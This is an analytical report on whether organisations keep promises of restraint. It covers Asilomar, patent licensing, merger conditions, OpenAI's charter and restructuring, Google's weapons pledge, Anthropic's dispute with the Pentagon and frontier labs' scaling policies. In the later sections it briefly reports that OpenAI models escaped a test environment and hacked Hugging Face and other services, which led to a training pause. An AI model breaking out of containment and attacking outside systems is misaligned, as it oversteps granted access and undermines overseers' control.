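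Scientists also gave up little by observing the pause. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment that only a small number of laboratories could have done. A biologist who cheated would have had to hide the results and so would have earned no credit for them. The pause also didn't stop anyone from preparing for what came next, and Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974. Restraint looked less reliable once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government's new rules did not yet allow. They said they destroyed the material and started again with an approved one.

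Historians who wrote about Asilomar for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 mostly moved away from the story of a few wise scientists. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a debate that at first stayed within a small circle, and examines how later interviews with witnesses helped turn it into a myth. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that a European organization of molecular biologists was central to drawing up guidelines on both sides of the ocean. The need for agreement across several countries counts a little against the charge that the pause was easy.

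Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, studied what followed Asilomar around Boston, where local governments wrote their own rules for gene splicing. Scheffler finds that these events made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there instead of holding it back. This suggests that a field can be cautious and still thrive, but it makes Asilomar a poor guide to races in which caution means losing the lead.

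*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting. It notes that individual scientists organized Asilomar, while states organized the convention. The convention also demanded far more, since states had to give up a class of weapon forever and the scientists had to wait only a few months. Asilomar seems a fair model for a short pause among people who publish their work and expect to meet again. Berg and his colleagues had called for the meeting in the same letter that asked for the pause, so anyone who disliked the pause knew roughly when they could argue against it.

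## Company promises about control, profit and permitted uses

Companies often promise restraint to get something, such as approval for a merger or the inclusion of their invention in an industry standard. By the time they have to keep the promise, they usually have what they wanted. But courts can enforce some of these promises, unlike a junta's promise to hold elections.

### Fair prices for patents

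A phone works on any network because manufacturers follow shared technical standards, many of which include patented inventions. Before a standards body adopts a patented invention, it usually asks the owner to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

Suppose a patented radio technique is worth 50 cents a phone more than a free alternative. While engineers are still choosing between the two, the patent's owner can't charge more than 50 cents. Once manufacturers have built their phones around the technique, switching might cost them $8 a phone, and the owner could charge almost $8.50, which economists call hold-up.

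Motorola had promised to license its patents used in Wi-Fi and video compression on fair terms. In letters to Microsoft in 2010, it asked for 2.25 percent of the price of products that used them, which Microsoft estimated would come to over $4 billion a year. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle calculated that fair terms came to about $1.8 million a year, and a jury ordered Motorola to pay $14.5 million in damages for breaking its promise. Motorola maintained that the letters were only opening offers.

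Patents can also pass to an owner who never made the promise. In 1994 National Semiconductor offered to license a networking technique to anyone for a single payment of $1,000, and engineers wrote the technique into the Ethernet standard. A later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, demanded far more. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it honor the original offer, though two of the five commissioners dissented.

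Nobody knows how common hold-up is, because most licence terms are secret. In *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014), an Intel lawyer and two outside attorneys added up the royalties patent owners had asked for and got about $120 on a $400 phone. The economists Alexander Galetovic and Stephen Haber, with the consultant Lew Zaretzki, estimated that owners had actually collected about 3.4 percent of the price, or $14 on the same phone. Galetovic, Haber and Ross Levine had also found that products relying on these patents fell in price faster than comparable products, which is hard to reconcile with widespread overcharging. Other economists reply that prices might have fallen even faster without overcharging. Patent owners, in turn, complain that manufacturers use their inventions for years before paying.

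The gap between $120 and $14 suggests that owners ask for much more than they get. Courts are one likely reason. Another is that most large owners want their inventions in the next standard too, so they need to stay on good terms with the people who vote on it.

### Promises made to get a merger approved

Merging companies can sometimes win approval by agreeing to sell part of the business or by making promises about their conduct, such as continuing to supply a rival. In 2017 the FTC reviewed all 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012. It studied 50 of them closely and judged that more than 80 percent had maintained or restored competition, though some took longer than it had hoped. Every sale of a complete, running business succeeded, compared with about 70 percent of sales of selected assets.

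Most of these orders required a sale, so they provide little evidence about whether companies keep promises. Only four of the 50 concerned mergers between companies at different stages of production, where regulators rely more on rules of conduct. The FTC counted all four as successes, but the sample is tiny and the agency was judging its own orders. The economist John Kwoka, who gathered published studies of completed mergers, found that prices tended to rise after deals approved with conduct rules. FTC economists objected that his sample was too small to support that conclusion.

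When Facebook was buying WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start linking users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information but left the merger in place. The fine was less than 1 percent of the purchase price, which is unlikely to deter a buyer who badly wants a deal.

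Facebook had described what it could do, which strictly isn't a promise. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum came closer to making one when he wrote on the day of the deal that nothing would change for users. WhatsApp published its new terms in 2016 and gave existing users 30 days to refuse the use of their data for Facebook advertising, so his assurance counts as openly revised. By mid-2018, both of WhatsApp's founders had left or announced they were leaving.

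### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that the offer would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The charter, including this offer, helped OpenAI appeal to recruits who worried about a reckless race.

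OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. Few companies would concede all three points about a competitor. Captain Traoré had similar discretion when he alone judged whether Burkina Faso was safe enough to hold elections.

Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left out the offer to step aside. It pointed to a blog post by Altman as a clue to the company's thinking. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If many companies and users have powerful AI, there is no single winner for OpenAI to step aside for.

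That is a coherent reason for dropping the clause. But OpenAI was always going to sacrifice the most under the clause when AGI looked close, and it left the clause out when many of its own staff thought AGI was close. The 2018 text was still on the company's website in June 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the offer still stands but hasn't yet been tested, or lapsed without notice when the new principles replaced it.

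OpenAI has a mixed record on the charter's less prominent clauses. It predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less research, so its later secrecy about how it builds its models didn't break the charter. It also promised to act diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest". *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Owning such shares isn't misconduct if people disclose them and stay out of the relevant decisions, but these holdings seem to fall short of a promise to minimize conflicts.

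### The profit cap and the promised computing power

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control because it needed more money than donors would give. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, for example, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

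OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap on investors' returns was meant to share the benefits and to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company ever has, so accepting it meant giving up little expected profit in 2019, but that amount grew every year.

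OpenAI openly revised its commitment to cap investors' profits, announcing in May 2025 that it would drop the cap. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* (2025) mentions the change in one sentence, under a headline about the decision to keep nonprofit control. Altman argued to employees that a cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a market with many strong competitors. OpenAI was still losing money, so it had no profits to pass on.

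OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come near providing the 20 percent. OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research groups.

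OpenAI could still show that it kept the promise as worded. The four years don't end until July 2027, and its supply of chips has grown so much that a fifth of what it had in 2023 would now be a small share of the total. But the company doesn't appear to have published figures for how much computing power it has used on alignment. Unless it does, "lapsed without notice" is probably the fairest verdict.

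### Who controls OpenAI

The nonprofit's board has used its power against the company's management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees thought the board had blundered, but many also owned shares they were about to sell in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

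A year later the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2024) presented the plan as a way to make the nonprofit "sustainable" and give the nonprofit and the business separate roles. It said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, the nonprofit would have become an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

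The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded charity alongside the business would leave the business free to become a "normal company". In *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and asked why safeguards that Altman told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles in 2024.

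The two attorneys general supervise charities and could have asked a court to stop the plan. OpenAI gave way in May 2025, when Altman told employees that the company had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) described the decision as the result of "serious deliberation" and complained of a campaign of harassment by Elon Musk.

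But OpenAI was under financial pressure to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. Under the compromise, investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit kept control, as the officials wanted.

OpenAI's restructuring went through in October 2025. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft has 27 percent, and other investors and employees have the remaining 47 percent (University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk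 sued OpenAI and lost*). The Foundation's stake will be worth a lot even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The old profit cap would have paid the nonprofit most if OpenAI became enormously successful, the outcome that had worried the founders.

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors and must consent to a sale or a change of mission. Before the details were final, critics argued in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* that this arrangement would give the mission a much weaker role than a legal duty to put it first. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the Foundation keep choosing the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake. This protects the Foundation's control, but it would also let the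 Foundation control the company with no money at stake.

The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company means less because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's agreement with California required that, within a year, there be one more director who served only the Foundation. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* grades this as meeting the minimum but not the intent. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants look very small next to the holdings, but the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months.

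Gioino (2026) noted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement with the restructuring. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the charter's one-sentence mission, written in 2018, doesn't contain the word either, although the next sentence refers to building "safe and beneficial" AGI.

California is now suing OpenAI, whose restructuring it allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in the suit, announced in November, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is isolating its tests better and spending more on oversight. No court has ruled on the claims.

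OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control was kept in part. The company announced that it would withdraw the promise, but public officials stopped it from doing so completely.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped start OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company. OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised it would remain a nonprofit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy said that Musk's donations had come without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026).

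In May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported that finding, as quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors did not have to say whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose once they had found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* also reports that by October Musk had not filed an appeal and the two sides were in mediation while his antitrust claims continued.

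So the case did not settle whether OpenAI kept its word. It also left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge the laboratory's conversion at all, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Deadlines for suing make a promise especially hard to enforce when a company moves away from it in small steps. In 2019, the nonprofit still fully controlled OpenAI and investors had accepted a cap on their returns, so a court might well have found no breach if a donor had sued then. Once the cap was gone, OpenAI could argue that the donor should have noticed any breach years earlier.

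### Google, DeepMind and weapons

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to press reports, DeepMind's founders had insisted that Google keep their technology out of military and intelligence work and set up an ethics board to oversee its use. Google never named the board's members. *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, later described a further agreement that would have given an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. After the sale, when the founders had less bargaining power, DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

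Google made a pledge about weapons under pressure from its staff. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published a list of AI applications it wouldn't pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the pledge may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

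Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who had helped negotiate the 2014 terms, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post cited worldwide competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, which is close to the argument Amodei and Aschenbrenner make for racing. Ten months later, the Pentagon launched a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini, which DeepMind develops.

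Google openly revised its weapons pledge after almost seven years. Whether Google kept the DeepMind terms is harder to judge, because it never published them. They seem to have lapsed without notice, though DeepMind's leaders may have agreed to release Google from them.

The staff's influence had faded by then. In 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, far fewer than the 4,000 who signed a protest letter in 2018. That spring, Google had dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

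In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It described the edit as making the document clearer and gave no notice that the ban had ended. After reporters at *The Intercept* noticed the change, OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission and that it still forbade customers to develop weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

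Anthropic's limits on military use faced a harder test, because the customer that objected to them could punish the company. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms allowed some uses barred to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

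In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

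In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He remarked that one threat against the company implied Claude was dangerous, while the other implied it was essential. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them. Anthropic could therefore drop the limit on weapons later without contradicting itself, and it would have a large say in deciding when AI had become reliable enough.

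The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military that relies on a product faces real uncertainty if the seller reserves control over lawful uses of it. This worry is reasonable, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to set military policy. But it is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easy.

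On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he later apologized for the message.

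Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to fight in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei "we are very close here" in a message about their draft contract, written a day after the date on the formal designation. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

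In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

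The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

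Anthropic kept its promise on both limits. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned share listing, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Giving up the limits would have harmed the company too. It recruits people who care about them, and it told the court that dropping them would erode its founding purpose. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

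In this case the government penalized Anthropic for keeping a promise, whereas theorists mostly worry that the penalty for breaking one will be too small. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can honor a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will give up revenue for a principle, but weaker evidence about what they would do with a decisive advantage, when they would be tempted to use the power themselves.

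### Law, money and staff

| Promise | Verdict | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola: fair licence terms | Broken | Law, which made it pay afterwards |
| WhatsApp: nothing will change for users | Openly revised | Money from advertising |
| OpenAI: stop and assist a safer rival | Not yet tested, or lapsed without notice | Nobody outside can enforce it |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits | Openly revised | Money, because investors wanted ordinary shares |
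| OpenAI: computing power for alignment | Probably lapsed without notice | Money, because other teams wanted the chips |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Kept in part | Law, through two attorneys general |
| DeepMind: ethics board and no military use | Apparently lapsed without notice | Google owned the company |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Openly revised | Staff in 2018, rivalry and money by 2025 |
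| OpenAI: no military use | Lapsed without notice | Money and a willing customer |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Kept | Its leaders' convictions, probably helped by staff |

The last column is partly guesswork because companies seldom admit that they changed a principle for money. The list also overrepresents promises that caused public disputes.

Legal enforcement was most effective when officials could withhold something the company still needed. OpenAI wanted a restructuring that two attorneys general could challenge, so the two could bargain with the company before it happened. By contrast, the European Commission fined Facebook three years after it bought WhatsApp, when undoing the deal would have been very disruptive. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial after the company had restructured. A company that has won a race would need fewer permissions, so officials would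 have fewer chances to bargain with it.

Employees have had the power to hold companies to their commitments, but they haven't reliably used it that way. In 2018, Google's employees forced it to make a promise. In 2023, OpenAI's employees prevailed over the board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Both groups succeeded because their employers couldn't quickly replace them. A walkout would be much less of a threat to a company whose own AI could do most of its research.

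## AI developers' promises to slow down or stop

Several AI developers have promised to stop work on a model if they can't make it safe. They made these promises while racing each other, and they have begun to face decisions about whether to keep them while their rivals are still only months behind. Many more companies have made the easier promise to be careful, and researchers have tried to score how well those companies kept it.

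### Scores for care

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024, and none had to slow down to keep them. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the text of the commitments, and the average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The average score for the security of model weights was 17 percent.

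These scores measure only what companies published about their conduct, because the researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Apart from one commitment to report on their models, the companies had never promised to publish anything. The scoring can underrate companies that publish little, and it can also overrate companies, since one with mediocre security and a persuasive web page might get full marks. The 17 percent is also a little unfair, because some of the signatories hardly develop models.

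OpenAI's top score shows how poorly disclosure can reflect conduct. The score covers a period in which the company dissolved the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. That promise wasn't one of the eight made to the White House, so it didn't affect the score. One of the 30 questions does ask whether a company advances AI safety research, but a company can earn that point by publishing research, regardless of how much computing power it gives the researchers.

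For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds.

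Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. That is a good reason to discount the letter grades, since a worried reviewer will probably give every company lower grades. It matters less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of the same document. Anthropic's versions are the easiest to compare because the company keeps the old ones on its website.

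### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much damage they could do, and listed the safeguards each level would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

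A year later, Anthropic issued a second version of its policy and listed where it had fallen short of the first. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. These failures were small, and the company disclosed them voluntarily. But it dealt with the late tests partly by loosening its schedule, lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

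Anthropic first had serious occasion to apply its safety policy in May 2025, when internal tests showed that a new model, Claude Opus 4, was better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company wasn't sure the model was dangerous enough to need level 3 safeguards but couldn't rule it out. It therefore released the model with those safeguards. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* judged that Anthropic had so far kept to its policy, but noted that the company assessed its own compliance and faced no penalty for a breach beyond possible damage to its reputation.

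Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a dispute over whether Anthropic kept a 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic could recognize the next level of danger before getting close to it. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained no full definition of level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy specified which capabilities would require level 4 safeguards. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and that these were still missing.

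Anthropic had made the change seven months before the promise fell due. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its website, but left it out of the main list of revisions. The promise to define level 4 therefore only just counts as openly revised, and the promise to apply level 3 safeguards counts as kept. About a week before the release, Anthropic had also lengthened the list of rogue insiders whom its level 3 security didn't need to stop, which it described as a minor revision.

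On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company's policy required a detailed case that any model past this threshold wasn't pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident that the threshold had not been crossed. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

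One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to a longer version of this argument in the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the fourth premise of the case for racing, that stopping alone only hands over the lead. Anthropic conceded that the situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

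Anthropic's pledge counts as openly revised because the company publicly withdrew it before it had to stop. The timing still looks bad, because the company was finding it harder to say that the conditions that would trigger the pledge hadn't been met.

### What the new policy still requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

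Where the danger is greatest, Anthropic's plan for itself falls well short of what it recommends for all developers. Anthropic thinks that any developer whose AI can do all the work of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost should make a strong argument that not even the most capable states could steal its model and cause a catastrophe with it. Its own plan at that point is to complete some ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze records of all its critical development work, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to keep out a determined intelligence agency.

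Anthropic still has some firm obligations. It has to publish regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, and it says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they were. The goals in the roadmaps are "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade itself on them in public. In April it added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as any company is.

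Anthropic may not be far from its danger threshold for automated research. It will treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic's definition uses a different baseline and a broader measure of capability, so the estimate doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. But it suggests that Anthropic gave up its old pledge at about the time when the pledge would have been most useful.

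Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He had also argued for this kind of flexibility before the pledge was in trouble. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared such commitments to a product's rough first release, which a company tries out and improves as it notices problems. He thought companies following the slower habits of mature industries would take far too long to produce useful rules.

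Karnofsky is right about the small print, but Anthropic had gained a good deal from people who didn't read it. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company had made a binding commitment, and staff, customers and lawmakers may all have relied on that impression. His comparison of safety policies to software also works better for some clauses than for others. A developer learns from experience which tests are useful, so it should revise its rules on testing. The comparison works less well for clauses revised because of competition, since Anthropic knew from the start that it had competitors.

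The reviewers for the AI Safety Index called changes like this one a "moving goalpost". GovAI was less critical. It preferred an honest policy to commitments the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Both reactions seem fair. Outsiders are better off learning in February that a company won't stop alone than finding out during an emergency, but they have lost the clearest promise to stop that any frontier developer had made.

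### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Google and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on their rivals before Anthropic did. In February 2025, Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards they require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

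| Company | What rivals would have to do | What the company would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Perhaps not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Perhaps loosen its requirements, after confirming that the danger had changed and announcing the decision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Convince Anthropic that they are following the stricter industry-wide standards | Follow those standards too |

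OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the three. It starts with strict safeguards, which OpenAI may loosen only after a rival does something specific, and OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google's clause is much looser, because rivals can trigger it by doing nothing. Anthropic's clause starts with the company's own milder plan and applies the stricter standards only if rivals also adopt them.

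The least careful rival may matter most under any of these clauses. If a company has five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of following strict standards, all five will do so only about a third of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, at least one won't, so Anthropic wouldn't have to follow the stricter standards and OpenAI might be free to loosen its own.

These clauses may be sincere. If Katzke and Futerman are right that racers face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the others to, then "we will if you will" is a sensible offer. But it works only if each company can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, all three could keep racing without breaking their word, each believing that a competitor had failed to meet its condition.

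### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down on its own twice in two months, although by the summer of 2026 a reader of these policies might reasonably have expected no frontier developer to do so.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, while it worked out further protections. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level. Astra took no part in the July attack, in which other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI had not named by mid-August.

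OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving a start date. Many other jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers, while smaller training runs continued.

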